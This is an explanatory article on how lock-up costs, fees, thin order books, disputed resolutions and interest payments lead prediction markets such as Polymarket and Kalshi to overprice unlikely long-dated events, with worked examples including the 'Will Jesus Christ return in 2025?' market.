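# How market mechanics overprice unlikely long-dated events in "Nothing Ever Happens" betting

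## Calculating what it costs to wait for a NO bet to pay

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade claims about future events, such as an election result or a ceasefire. Many readers take the price of a claim as the probability of the event, so if a claim costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, they put the chance at about 20%. The two largest exchanges are Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, which operates under US federal regulation. Manifold, a smaller site, uses play money.

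"Nothing Ever Happens" is a half-serious rule among prediction market users to bet against dramatic events happening by a given date. The rule makes money if unlikely events trade above their real chances. Some of that overpricing may arise because people like long odds and exciting stories, but some comes from the way the markets work. The simplest mechanical cause is that a bet ties up money until the answer is known.

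### Shares, collateral and settlement

In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. The losing share pays nothing. One share of each is always worth $1 in total at settlement, when holders can exchange winning shares for money, so the two prices add up to about $1. If YES trades at 3 cents, NO trades at about 97 cents.

Traders supply the dollar of collateral that backs each pair of shares. If one person buys YES at 3 cents and another buys NO at 97 cents, Polymarket holds the full dollar until resolution, the official decision on whether the event happened, and then pays it to the winner. Either trader can leave early by selling their share, and anyone who holds both shares can cancel them for $1 immediately. A sale only passes the wait to the buyer, because Polymarket keeps the dollar until someone cancels the pair or the question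 resolves.

Questions with several possible answers work the same way. Each answer, which Polymarket calls a condition, has its own pair of shares. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that the conditions must cover every possible outcome and that only one can come true.

### Why a 73.3% share of NO answers proves no edge

On 12 April 2026, Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, published the code for Nothing Ever Happens, a bot that buys only NO on non-sports Polymarket questions. Crispin justified the strategy by observing that 73.4% of Polymarket questions resolve to NO. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* checked this figure against Polymarket's accuracy page, which put it at 73.3%.

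That figure means little without the prices buyers paid. Someone who wins 73.3% of the time breaks even at 73.3 cents a share and loses money above that. A buyer who pays 75 cents for NO gains 25 cents in 73.3% of cases and loses 75 cents in the rest, for an average loss of 1.7 cents a share, though Protos judged that the profit at that price barely covers the losing bets. After the announcement went viral, Crispin acknowledged that the bot had to buy below 73 cents in the long run. Its default ceiling is 65 cents, and it looks for new markets where NO costs closer to 50 cents.

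The bot's price ceiling makes the 73.3% figure a poor guide to how often its bets will win. The figure is an average over all questions, including those on which NO cost 99 cents from the first day. If NO costs 65 cents, other traders see a fair chance of YES, and there is no reason to think that 73.3% of those questions will end in NO. If prices match how often events happen, NO shares bought at 65 cents win 65% of the time and the bot earns nothing on average. The way exchanges list questions also raises the share of NOs. An election with ten candidates, listed as ten yes-or-no questions, produces nine NOs and one YES however accurately traders price them.

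Protos reported that the bot was losing money, but its $2,859 portfolio was mostly for demonstration, so its results are weak evidence for or against the rule. Testing the rule requires comparing the price of each NO share with how often such shares win. Even a NO share that wins often enough to justify its price can be a bad purchase if the buyer has to wait a long time for the $1 payout.

### The no-trade range

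*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives a simple example. A trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and sees YES at 50 cents, so she expects to make 10 cents a share, a 20% return. That is an excellent trade if the market settles tomorrow, but if it settles in five years, a bond at 4% a year would return almost 22% over the same period with far less risk. So she buys the bond, and the price of YES stays at 50 cents even though she believes it is too low.

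The opportunity cost of a NO bet is what the locked money would have earned in its best alternative use. Pricing this cost requires the discount factor D, which is today's value of $1 received at settlement. At a yearly rate r over T years, D = 1/(1+r)^T. At 4%, a dollar due in one year is worth 96.2 cents now.

Suppose a trader believes the event has probability p, cares only about average returns, pays no fees, earns no interest on the position and holds it until settlement. If YES costs y, then NO costs 1 − y.

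- A YES share pays $1 with probability p, so it is worth pD today. The trader buys YES only if y < pD.
- A NO share pays $1 with probability 1 − p, so it is worth (1 − p)D today. The trader buys NO only if 1 − y < (1 − p)D, which is the same as y > 1 − (1 − p)D.

The no-trade range, where neither share beats the trader's other uses of the money, runs from pD to 1 − (1 − p)D. Its width is 1 − D, which depends on the rate and the wait but not on p. The midpoint is pD + (1 − D)/2, an average of p and 50% with weights D and 1 − D. As the wait gets longer, D shrinks and the midpoint moves towards 50%.

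The width of the range equals the cost of waiting. A complete set costs $1 today and pays $1 later, so the YES and NO owners together give up 1 − D by waiting, and the price of YES determines how they split that cost. The NO owner bears all of it at the bottom of the range, and the YES owner bears all of it at the top.

For an event at 50%, a range four cents wide hardly matters. For an unlikely event it can swamp the probability altogether. Here is the range for a trader who believes p = 0.5%:

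| Yearly return elsewhere | Years to settlement | D | Bottom of range | Midpoint | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 0.962 | 0.5 cents | 2.4 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 4% | 3 | 0.889 | 0.4 cents | 6.0 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 10% | 1 | 0.909 | 0.5 cents | 5.0 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 10% | 3 | 0.751 | 0.4 cents | 12.8 cents | 25.2 cents |

With three years left, a trader who thinks an event has a 1-in-200 chance and can earn 4% a year elsewhere has no reason to bet against it, even when YES trades at 11.5 cents. If the trader can earn 10% elsewhere, the same is true at 25 cents.

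Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the same range by fixing the price and working out which beliefs keep a trader out of the market. Their version shows that when YES trades at a low price, the wait deters NO buyers more than YES buyers. Suppose YES trades at 5 cents and traders want a 10% return over the life of the market. Anyone who puts the chance above 5.5% will buy YES. But no one will buy NO, even if they are certain that the event won't happen, because a 5-cent profit on a 95-cent bet is a return of only 5.3%.

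### Who is willing to pay for YES?

These calculations show that lock-up permits overpricing, but not that it causes it. A trader who thinks an event has a 0.5% chance of happening won't buy NO to push the YES price down from 4 cents, but won't buy YES at 4 cents either, so something else has to hold the price near the top of the range.

The formulas give the minimum disagreement needed to create a new pair of shares. Suppose both sides have the same D and hold until settlement. The YES buyer must then believe the probability is above y/D, and the NO buyer must believe it is below 1 − (1 − y)/D. Their beliefs must therefore differ by more than 1/D − 1, which is four percentage points for one year at 4%. If every trader thinks the chance is between zero and 1%, no two traders disagree enough, and the market should be empty.

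*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) argues that where traders disagree, the cheaper side has an advantage, which it calls a money-at-risk asymmetry. When YES is priced low, a YES buyer ties up a few cents a share and a NO buyer ties up most of a dollar, so the same pricing error in cents earns the YES buyer a much higher return. Maresca illustrates this with a two-cent error at a price of around 20 cents. Buying YES for 18 cents when it is worth 20 returns 11.1%, while buying NO for 80 cents when it is worth 82 returns 2.5%. If both traders could earn 4% elsewhere over the same period, only the YES buyer would make the trade.

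The contrast is starker at lower prices. If YES trades at 3 cents with a year to go, someone who thinks the event has a 4% chance expects a 33% return from buying YES. Someone who thinks it has a 1% chance expects about 2% from buying NO, and would do better with a Treasury bill. So the optimist trades and moves the price while the sceptic stays out, even though the sceptic's estimate is two cents from the price and the optimist's is only one.

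The number of optimists can be small. In the model that Page and Clemen extend, every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on one side. Without discounting, the market settles at the price that equals the share of traders who think YES is underpriced. At 3 cents, the 3% of traders buying YES balance the 97% buying NO.

When the price is low, adding a wait to this model makes more potential NO buyers than YES buyers drop out, because the range of beliefs that keeps people out is wider below the price than above it. But each of those NO buyers would have bought fewer shares, because NO is expensive, and for a small discount the two effects cancel exactly. The price then rises if more traders hold beliefs just below it than just above it. That seems a safe assumption for most far-fetched events, where fewer traders hold beliefs at higher probabilities. Page and Clemen also simulated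 markets of 10,000 traders and found the same pull towards 50%, strongest for prices near zero or one.

So a waiting cost and a few optimists can together keep the price of an unlikely event high. This effect is harder to explain when almost no trader expects the event.

### The market on the return of Jesus Christ

In March 2025 Polymarket opened the question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" Within three days traders had wagered over $100,000, and YES had gone as high as 5 cents before steadying at 3. Eric Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, pointed out that a trader could make more than $13,000 by betting NO, but pushing the price down to 1% would have meant locking up over $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%.

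The no-trade range fits the early price quite well. For a trader who is certain of NO (p = 0), the top of the range is 1 − D, or 2.9 cents with nine months left and a safe investment returning 4% a year. With YES at 3 cents, NO paid almost exactly what the safe investment did.

In the replies to Neyman's post, one reader calculated that NO at 97.3 cents paid about 3.6% a year, against roughly 4.0% on a one-year Treasury bill. Another noted that bank certificates of deposit were paying 4% to 4.5%, and concluded that even those who bought NO at 96 cents had made a bad trade. But the second reader was comparing a nine-month return with yearly rates. Annualized, the return on NO at 96 cents is 5.6%.

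Such a rate was available for a while. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported the gain when the market settled at NO, and put the total staked at $3.3 million. IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* (2026) adds that the 5.5% applied to people who bought NO around Easter, before fees, and that it beat Treasury bills. A 5.5% yearly return from Easter to the end of December implies a YES price of about 3.7 cents, a cent above the top of the range for someone who could earn 4% elsewhere. BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* reported YES down to 2 cents in mid-July, by which time the top of the range had fallen to 1.8 cents.

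The price therefore fell roughly in line with the waiting cost and stayed slightly above it. The waiting cost explains why few people sold YES down to zero. The extra cent at Easter needs another explanation, such as better uses for the money within Polymarket or doubts about whether Polymarket would pay out correctly. Scott Alexander argues in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that taxes, trading costs and the risk of a wrong resolution often make small or even medium errors not worth correcting, given what else one can do with the money.

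### YES as a bet on other people's need for cash

Neyman considered three kinds of YES buyer and doubted them all: people who believed the Second Coming had a 3% chance, people who expected Polymarket to resolve the question wrongly, and people who bought it as a joke. Jesse Richardson, a friend who trades on Polymarket, suggested that YES buyers might instead be betting that NO holders would want their cash back before the end of the year.

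An example from the replies drops the assumption that everyone holds until settlement, and neither trader in it needs to think that Jesus might return. One has bought NO on Jesus returning at 97 cents, and in November sees YES on Zohran Mamdani winning the New York mayoral election at 70 cents, but thinks the real chance is 85%. Selling the NO share for 95 cents means a loss of 2 cents, but 95 cents put into the Mamdani market has an expected payout of about $1.15, against the $1 that NO would eventually pay, so the trader sells. A YES holder who paid 3 cents can then buy that NO share for 95 cents and cancel the pair for $1, gaining 2 cents, or two-thirds of the original stake.

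Neyman says this trade has worked before. In late October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, YES on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky traded at around 0.3 cents, as did YES on Donald Trump winning Massachusetts. Neyman estimated Harris's actual chance in Kentucky at 0.1%. On election day, such prices jumped to about 1.5 cents. Neyman attributes this to NO holders who badly needed cash for other election bets. Anyone who had bought at 0.3 cents and sold at 1.5 cents got back five times their money.

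Earlier that year the gap was larger. In June 2024 a bet on a Democratic win in Kentucky cost 6.5 cents, although Neyman thought the real chance was closer to 1%. For a trader who believes p, the yearly return on NO is ((1 − p)/(1 − y))^(1/T) − 1, or about 16% here. If traders passed up that return because they had better uses for their money, the rate in D should be at least 16%, about three times what a Treasury bill paid at the time. Cash was scarcer inside Polymarket than outside it because users needed cryptocurrency to fund an account, transfers took days while good trades disappeared in minutes, and the site was off limits to Americans. Neyman expected the effect to be strongest in election years.

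The Kentucky prices fit the theory, but they would look the same if many new gamblers had arrived on election day to buy longshots. Neyman doesn't show who was selling NO or what they did with the proceeds.

One reader of the post also doubted that buying YES on Jesus was a good trade on average. The passing of time pushes the price of YES down, because at any fixed price NO becomes a better deal as the deadline approaches. If YES still cost 3 cents in December, NO would pay 3% in a month, or 44% a year, and people would rush to buy it. So YES holders profit only if demand for cash grows fast enough to outweigh this decline. In 2025, someone who bought YES at 3 cents in March could have sold at Easter for around a fifth more, but would have lost a third by mid-July if they had held on.

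Another reply argued that the whole effect should vanish if trading were cheap enough. Because the payout is nearly certain, a trader with money stuck in NO could borrow against it from a bank, and the price would then reflect ordinary interest rates. Nobody seems to have offered such loans on Polymarket at the time. Interest paid by the platform addresses part of the same problem by making the wait less expensive.

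### Other reasons to hold YES

The best-informed reply came second-hand from Semiotic Rivalry, a leading Manifold user, who had written on Twitter that they knew the top YES holders, that these were very smart people, and that the cash argument was only part of the explanation. The rest was the rewards that Polymarket pays traders for keeping offers to buy and sell posted. According to another reader, when the price is below 10 cents or above 90, traders earn these rewards only if they post offers on both sides. Some of the bids for YES may therefore have come from people who were collecting the rewards and had no view on the Second Coming.

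Several readers thought that Neyman had given up on the simpler explanations too soon. They said that plenty of people will spend a few hundred dollars on a joke, and cited the market in novelty digital art as proof. Others suggested that some buyers hoped to bring an event closer by raising its price. One reader observed that sincere believers are unlikely to buy, because the Gospel of Matthew teaches that nobody can know the date. Readers also gave more support than Neyman had to the possibility of a wrong resolution, pointing to questions that Polymarket had already settled incorrectly.

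Side bets on a market's price give traders another motive to move it. InGame criticised Polymarket for offering such bets, including on the Jesus market, for this reason. In September 2024, when Polymarket took bets on who would lead its presidential market on a given day, a group of traders bet heavily on Harris and against Trump in the main market. A market as thin as the Jesus one would be much cheaper to move.

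One reader argued that the Jesus market is a poor guide to serious questions because buyers and sellers agreed that the real chance was zero. When a disaster could actually happen, a NO buyer risks losing the whole stake and may want extra payment for that risk, as an insurer does. A YES price of 3.5 cents on an event that everyone puts at 3% could then be reasonable for both sides, even with no waiting cost. The no-trade range assumes that traders care only about average returns, so for such events its top is likely to be too low for anyone who dislikes risk.

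## Subtracting fees, thin order books and disputed outcomes

The calculations so far assumed that trading is free and that the exchange settles every question correctly and on time. Trading costs and the risk of late or incorrect settlement lower the return on NO, so YES can trade higher before anyone has a reason to sell it.

### One NO share at 96 cents

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses the market on the return of Christ as its example because NO traded there at around 96 cents for months. Someone who buys NO at 96 cents a year before the market resolves earns 4 cents, or 4.2%, if NO wins.

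If the event has a 0.5% chance of happening, the average payout is 99.5 cents and the expected return falls to about 3.6%. A further 0.5% chance that the exchange wrongly settles the question as YES lowers the average payout by another half cent and the expected return to about 3.1%. Mistakes can favour NO holders only if the event happens, so for a very unlikely event nearly all the risk of error falls on them. Each percentage point of that risk removes a quarter of the 4-cent gain.

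Delay lowers the annual return even if the payout is certain. Gebele and Matthes point out that three dates may differ: when everyone knows the outcome, when the market is scheduled to end and when winners can collect. If settlement comes three months late, the buyer earns the same 4 cents over 15 months, and the gross return drops from 4.2% to 3.3% a year.

A question's rules can cause a delay of that length. The day before the 2024 US presidential election, Lake (2024) reported in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* that Polymarket had added a notice to its main election market to warn that winners might not be paid until the inauguration, 11 weeks after the vote.

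### Trading fees in late 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi both charge fees that are highest for shares at 50 cents and shrink as the price nears zero or $1. On Polymarket, the fee for trading C shares at price x is C × rate × x × (1 − x), and only the taker, the trader who accepts a posted offer, pays it. Until 20 November 2026, the rate was 0.04 for both tech and politics. It is now 0.05 for tech and elections and 0.01 for other politics, while geopolitical questions remain free.

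In an older filing with its US regulator, Kalshi gave the same formula with a rate of 0.07, rounded the fee up to the next cent, and listed no settlement fee. Recent evidence suggests that the rate still applies. River Markets, which sells trading tools, reports that an order for 50,000 Kalshi contracts in July 2026 cost $598 in taker fees, compared with $155 for a maker. That is close to the four-to-one ratio between 0.07 and the maker rate of 0.0175 that InGame reported. According to Kalshi's *Fees*, some markets have their own rates, and only some charge makers.

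| Market | Rate | Fee to buy NO at 96 cents | Fee to sell NO early at 98 cents | Purchase fee as share of the 4-cent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: tech, elections, finance | 0.05 | 0.19 cents | 0.10 cents | 4.8% |
| Polymarket: other politics, economics, culture | 0.01 | 0.04 cents | 0.02 cents | 1.0% |
| Polymarket: geopolitics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalshi: general rate | 0.07 | 0.27 cents | 0.14 cents | 6.7% |

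A fee of 0.19 cents is 0.2% of the stake but nearly 5% of the possible gain, because the stake is 24 times the gain. The fee's share of the gain hardly changes as NO gets more expensive. At a NO price of n, the fee is rate × n × (1 − n) and the gain is 1 − n, so that share is rate × n.

Flat fees are much harder on NO buyers. Robinhood, a US brokerage, charges 2 cents a contract, according to InGame (2026). That is half the gain on a NO share bought at 96 cents and the entire gain on one bought at 98 cents.

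Rounding has a similar effect on very small orders. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange keeps most customers' balances in whole cents. Someone who buys a single NO contract at 96 cents therefore pays a fee of 1 cent instead of 0.27 cents, and that full cent is a quarter of the 4-cent gain. On 100 contracts, rounding adds almost nothing.

Fees are a modest deduction for most NO buyers. They also can't explain overpriced YES shares on wars and ceasefires at Polymarket, which charges no fees on geopolitical trades.

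### When the displayed price isn't available

An order book lists the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. Websites often display the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, although nobody has offered to trade at that price. Suppose the best bid for YES is 1 cent and the best ask is 7 cents. The midpoint is 4 cents, which implies that NO costs 96 cents. But a NO buyer who wants to trade immediately must trade with the highest bidder for YES, who will pay only 1 cent, so NO costs 99 cents. If NO wins, the buyer earns about 1% rather than the 4.2% implied by the midpoint.

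Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, recorded Polymarket's order books from February to April 2026 and compared 600 markets. The median spread was about 4% for shares priced between 40 and 60 cents, and 13% to 18% for those below 10 cents. If these are percentages of the share's own price, a 4-cent YES share has a spread of 0.5 to 0.7 cents. But in the 100 busiest markets, the typical trade was almost exactly at the midpoint, so spreads are mostly a problem in quiet markets.

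The next table adds a fee and a spread to the purchase at 96 cents. It assumes that the position earns no interest and that 96 cents is the midpoint of a one-cent spread, so the buyer pays 96.5 cents.

| Deduction, added to those above it | Total cost | Average payout | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 cents | 100 cents | 4.2% |
| 0.5% chance of the event | 96.0 cents | 99.5 cents | 3.6% |
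| 0.5% chance of a wrongful YES | 96.0 cents | 99.0 cents | 3.1% |
| Polymarket fee at 0.05 | 96.2 cents | 99.0 cents | 2.9% |
| One-cent spread | 96.7 cents | 99.0 cents | 2.4% |
| Settlement three months late | 96.7 cents | 99.0 cents | 1.9% |

If waiting were the only cost, a trader who put the chance at 0.5% and could earn 4% elsewhere would buy NO once YES rose above 4.3 cents, the top of the no-trade range. With every deduction in the table, the same trader would wait until the YES midpoint reached about 6.5 cents, a threshold about 50% higher. Not every purchase incurs all of these costs, and the two 0.5% chances are assumptions.

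The number of shares on offer limits the profit further. Dubach found that the best price typically held only 14% of the shares available at the ten best prices, so a large order soon has to fill at worse prices. Suppose an order book has 2,000 NO shares at 96 cents, 3,000 at 97 cents and 5,000 at 98 cents, each with an average payout of 99 cents. Before fees, the first 2,000 return 3.1% on average, for an expected profit of $60, while the last 5,000 return 1%. A trader who requires a 3% return would buy only the first 2,000, and $60 may be too little to justify the time spent reading the market's rules.

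Patient buyers can avoid some of these costs by posting their own bids. If someone bids 95.5 cents for NO and a seller accepts, the buyer pays no fee on Polymarket and has an expected return of 3.7%, given the same two 0.5% chances. But a seller may never accept the bid, or may accept it just after news that makes the event more likely.

Selling before settlement frees the money, but the trader must cross the spread again and usually pay a second fee. Suppose nothing happens for six months and the midpoint of NO rises from 96 to 98 cents. With the same one-cent spread, the buyer who paid 96.7 cents including the fee sells at 97.5 and keeps 97.4 after the second fee. The gain is only 0.7 cents, or about 1.5% a year, even though the midpoint rose 2 cents. Waiting until the last weeks may make it harder to sell, because Dubach found fewer shares on offer in markets closer to resolution.

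### How Polymarket decides who won

For most questions Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders act as the final judges. Polymarket describes these steps:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
2. Anyone may dispute the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
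3. A dispute opens a second round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to a vote.
4. Traders submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours, and UMA token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total to resolve. That delay barely affects the annual return on a share held for a year, so the bigger risk is that the question resolves incorrectly.

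A market can settle on a wrong answer without any vote. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written about a baseball market that Polymarket settled incorrectly, notes that the system only works if someone disputes a false proposal. A NO holder with a few hundred dollars at stake has to notice the false proposal within two hours and risk $750 to dispute it. If the dispute goes to a vote and fails, the proposer receives half of the disputer's bond as a bounty, according to an older Polymarket page.

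Votes can also go against what a market's wording seems to require. In March 2025, UMA voters resolved a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. They chose YES, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but refused to refund people who had bought NO.

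Later disputes were about events that had partly happened. In November 2025 Polymarket opened its US exchange to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as going live. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the question went to a vote in early December. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) described a similar argument over an interim agreement with Iran, where the rules required a "permanent" peace deal. In both cases, a NO buyer could have been right that the full event wouldn't happen and still risked losing the whole stake.

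These are conspicuous failures among a very large number of questions, so they don't show how often NO holders lose wrongly. The chance also varies with the question, and should be much lower for the return of Christ than for a "deal", a "launch" or a "ceasefire", where governments and companies often take partial steps.

### Why known mispricings can last

Well-informed traders may not correct a mispricing quickly, although economists once assumed they would. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In their model, the traders who understand a market best mostly invest other people's money. If a mispricing grows before it disappears, these traders show losses, and their investors can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. Some investors withdraw their money, which forces the traders to sell when the opportunity is at its best. Traders who foresee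 these withdrawals invest less from the start.

NO shares fit the model well. If a rumour pushes NO from 96 cents to 90, the buyer is down 6%, more than a full year's gain, even if the rumour is false. Someone trading their own savings has no investors to answer to, but may still need the cash before the price recovers.

In *Prediction Markets: Tales from the Election* (2021), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described using Augur, a blockchain-based market, to buy $2,000 of shares that would pay out if Trump lost the 2020 US election. After Trump had lost, other traders were still willing to bet on him, so Buterin kept buying. His position eventually reached $308,249 and earned him $56,803.

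That profit is about 18% of the position, made in under four months. A Treasury bill would have paid almost nothing over that time, so ordinary interest can't explain why the price stayed wrong for so long. Buterin blamed the need to lock up large sums, the technical difficulty of placing the bet, and well-informed people's reluctance to believe the market could be so wrong. The last reason is psychological, and we also can't tell from his account how much of the mispricing came from mechanical obstacles and how much from Trump supporters who thought the courts might still overturn the result.

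### Borrowing against a NO share

A trader who could borrow against NO shares could hold them and still use the money elsewhere. In 2025, a start-up called Gondor set out to offer such loans on Polymarket positions. How much the loans help depends on the interest rate, and a lender has good reason to charge more than a nearly certain NO share earns.

NO shares are poor collateral because their price can fall from 96 cents to nothing within minutes of a news report, before the lender can sell them. Suppose the lender can claim only the shares and has a 1% chance of losing the whole loan, made up of a 0.5% chance that the event happens and a 0.5% chance that the market wrongly resolves YES. If the lender could earn a safe 4% elsewhere, it would have to charge about 5.1% (1.04/0.99 − 1) to match that return on average. A NO share bought at 96 cents returns at most 4.2%, so borrowing at that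 rate to buy it loses money.

At 5.1% interest, a trader who buys NO entirely with borrowed money breaks even when YES costs 4.8 cents. Cheap loans would therefore still leave this unlikely event priced at almost five times its assumed 1% chance. They would matter more to traders with much better uses for their cash, such as those who sold NO on longshots before the 2024 election. Someone who can earn 16% elsewhere gains by borrowing at 5.1% and can keep the NO share.

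## Interest, conversion and loans: how platforms reduce the cost of waiting

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting more easily than an outside lender can, because it already holds the dollar behind each pair of shares. It can pay interest on that dollar or release part of it before the question resolves. Manifold, which issues its own play money, can also lend freely against open bets.

### Interest on open positions

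Kalshi began paying interest on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. The rate moves with the Federal Reserve's and was 3.50% in December 2026. Kalshi values each account at midnight Eastern time, using the last traded prices, and pays interest monthly. Only US users with an average balance of at least $250 qualify.

Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a holding reward of 4% a year, paid from its own treasury, but only on selected markets. It checks the value of each position at a random moment every hour. In its example, a user with 30,000 YES shares at 53 cents and 10,000 NO shares at 45 cents holds $20,400 in positions and earns about 9 cents an hour. In March 2026 the eligible list had 13 questions, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and nine of them concerned events due before 2027. Anyone who bet NO on another subject earned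 no reward while waiting. According to Polymarket, the rate was still 4% in December 2026.

When an exchange pays interest, most of it goes to NO owners on unlikely events, because they have put up most of the money. At 4% interest, a complete set of one YES and one NO share earns 4 cents a year. If YES costs 4 cents, the NO owner gets about 3.8 cents of that interest and the YES owner gets the rest.

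The effect on the no-trade range is easy to calculate if traders spend their interest on more of the same shares. The number of shares then grows at the interest rate i, whatever happens to the price, and the discount factor becomes D = ((1 + i)/(1 + r))^T. Here is the top of the range for the trader from the earlier table, who puts the event at 0.5%:

| Yearly return elsewhere | Years to settlement | Top of range, no interest | Top of range, 4% interest |
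|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 4.3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 4% | 3 | 11.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 10% | 1 | 9.5 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 10% | 3 | 25.2 cents | 15.9 cents |

If the interest matches what the trader could earn elsewhere, waiting costs nothing and the range shrinks to the trader's own estimate. But the exchanges pay about as much interest as a savings account, and Maresca points out that many traders would otherwise buy something riskier, such as stocks. For someone who expects 10% a year from stocks, that interest removes less than half of the three-year range.

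Interest also doesn't protect the stake, because a NO share can become worthless, whereas a Treasury bill returns the money with certainty. The payments shrink when the position loses value. In Maresca's example, a trader who pays $500 for 1,000 shares at 50 cents earns interest on only $250 after the price halves. Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader can't lock in 4% for three years as a bondholder can.

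### Maresca's simulated traders

By February 2026, too few long markets had resolved under the new policies for Maresca to measure their effect on real prices. Maresca instead ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000, saw 200 random draws to help estimate the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, and then traded for ten rounds. The event was four days away in half of the markets and two years away in the other half, and half of the markets in each group paid interest. Traders put the money they kept out of the market into a safe asset returning 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%.

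| Market | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. If we average the error over all ten rounds, the wait added only 0.32 points, and the improvement from interest was not statistically significant. Interest had a much larger effect on how much money stayed in the market. It did little to narrow the spread, which remained about twice as wide as in the markets that settled in four days.

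An error of 0.72 points is much smaller than earlier estimates. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to the same conditions predicted about 6 points, and Page and Clemen had found 4.7 to 10.9 points in real markets with more than 100 days left. Maresca suggests that much of the mispricing in real markets occurs because distant events are harder to predict. The simulation excluded this effect by giving traders equally good information at both horizons.

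But the simulation also left out people who buy YES because they find it funny or want the event to happen. Its traders had 200 draws each, so most of their estimates would have been within about three points of the truth. A waiting cost mainly stops sceptics from correcting a price that others have pushed up, and almost nobody in the simulation was pushing it up. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that waiting alone moves prices very little, but much weaker evidence about a market full of enthusiasts.

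There are other reasons for caution. Language models tend to trade more rationally than people do, and Maresca dropped the most cautious traders after a pilot because they rarely bet. Each market also stood alone, so traders never needed cash for a better bet on the same exchange. Neyman attributed the 2024 Kentucky prices to that need. The error figure counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't directly measure how overpriced the longshots were.

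### Kalshi's prices and Polymarket's selective rewards

Gebele and Matthes compared prices on the two real exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. For each week before a market's end, they took the 99.9th percentile of prices, which shows how close to $1 the most certain shares get. This price was closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket in most weeks, and it fell less on Kalshi as the wait grew. Interest would produce that pattern, but differences in fees, users, subjects or trust in how each exchange settles questions might also produce it. Gebele and Matthes call the comparison suggestive and don't treat it as a measure of interest's effect.

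They also warn that Polymarket's rewards could worsen prices in markets that don't receive them. A trader can buy a complete set in a rewarded market for $1, earn 4 cents a year whether or not the event happens, and cancel the set whenever they need the cash.

For a trader whose money would otherwise sit idle on Polymarket, a NO share that paid 2% over a year was worth buying before the reward existed. Now it has to pay more than 4%. For an event with a 0.5% chance of happening, this raises the lowest YES price at which the trader will buy NO from 0.5 cents to 4.3 cents. Gebele and Matthes did not yet see the effect clearly in the data, and it would be small if most traders already compared Polymarket with a savings account. Kalshi pays the same rate on all event markets and on idle cash, so it doesn't favour some markets over others in this way.

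### Turning NO shares back into cash

Polymarket can also shorten the wait itself when a question has several rival outcomes. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are running for an office and exactly one will win. A trader owns a NO share on A and a NO share on B:

| Winner | NO on A pays | NO on B pays | Total | $1 in cash plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
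| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

The two NO shares will pay at least $1 whoever wins, so that dollar doesn't need to stay locked up until the election. Polymarket's conversion mechanism, negRisk, lets the trader swap them for $1 immediately and a YES share on C. This is safe for the exchange because Polymarket never splits the payout in such markets between two outcomes.

Now suppose that A and B have almost no chance and that settlement is a year away. YES on C is then nearly certain to pay $1 in a year, which at 4% interest is worth 96.2 cents today. The NO shares on A and B convert into $1 plus that YES share, so together they are worth $1.962, or 98.1 cents each. Without conversion, each would be worth 96.2 cents, so conversion halves the discount on each share from 3.8 cents to 1.9 cents.

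Traders can profit by enforcing this. If the two NO shares sold for 96.2 cents each, someone could buy both for $1.924, convert them into $1 and a YES share on C, sell that share for 96.2 cents and keep 3.8 cents immediately. Their purchases would raise the price of NO and lower the price of YES on the two hopeless candidates.

The discount shrinks as the number of candidates grows. Converting m NO shares on different outcomes releases m − 1 dollars and leaves YES shares on all the other outcomes. If all m outcomes are very unlikely, the average NO price is about 1 − (1 − D)/m. In a race with one near-certain winner and seven very unlikely candidates, the 3.8-cent discount falls to about half a cent per share.

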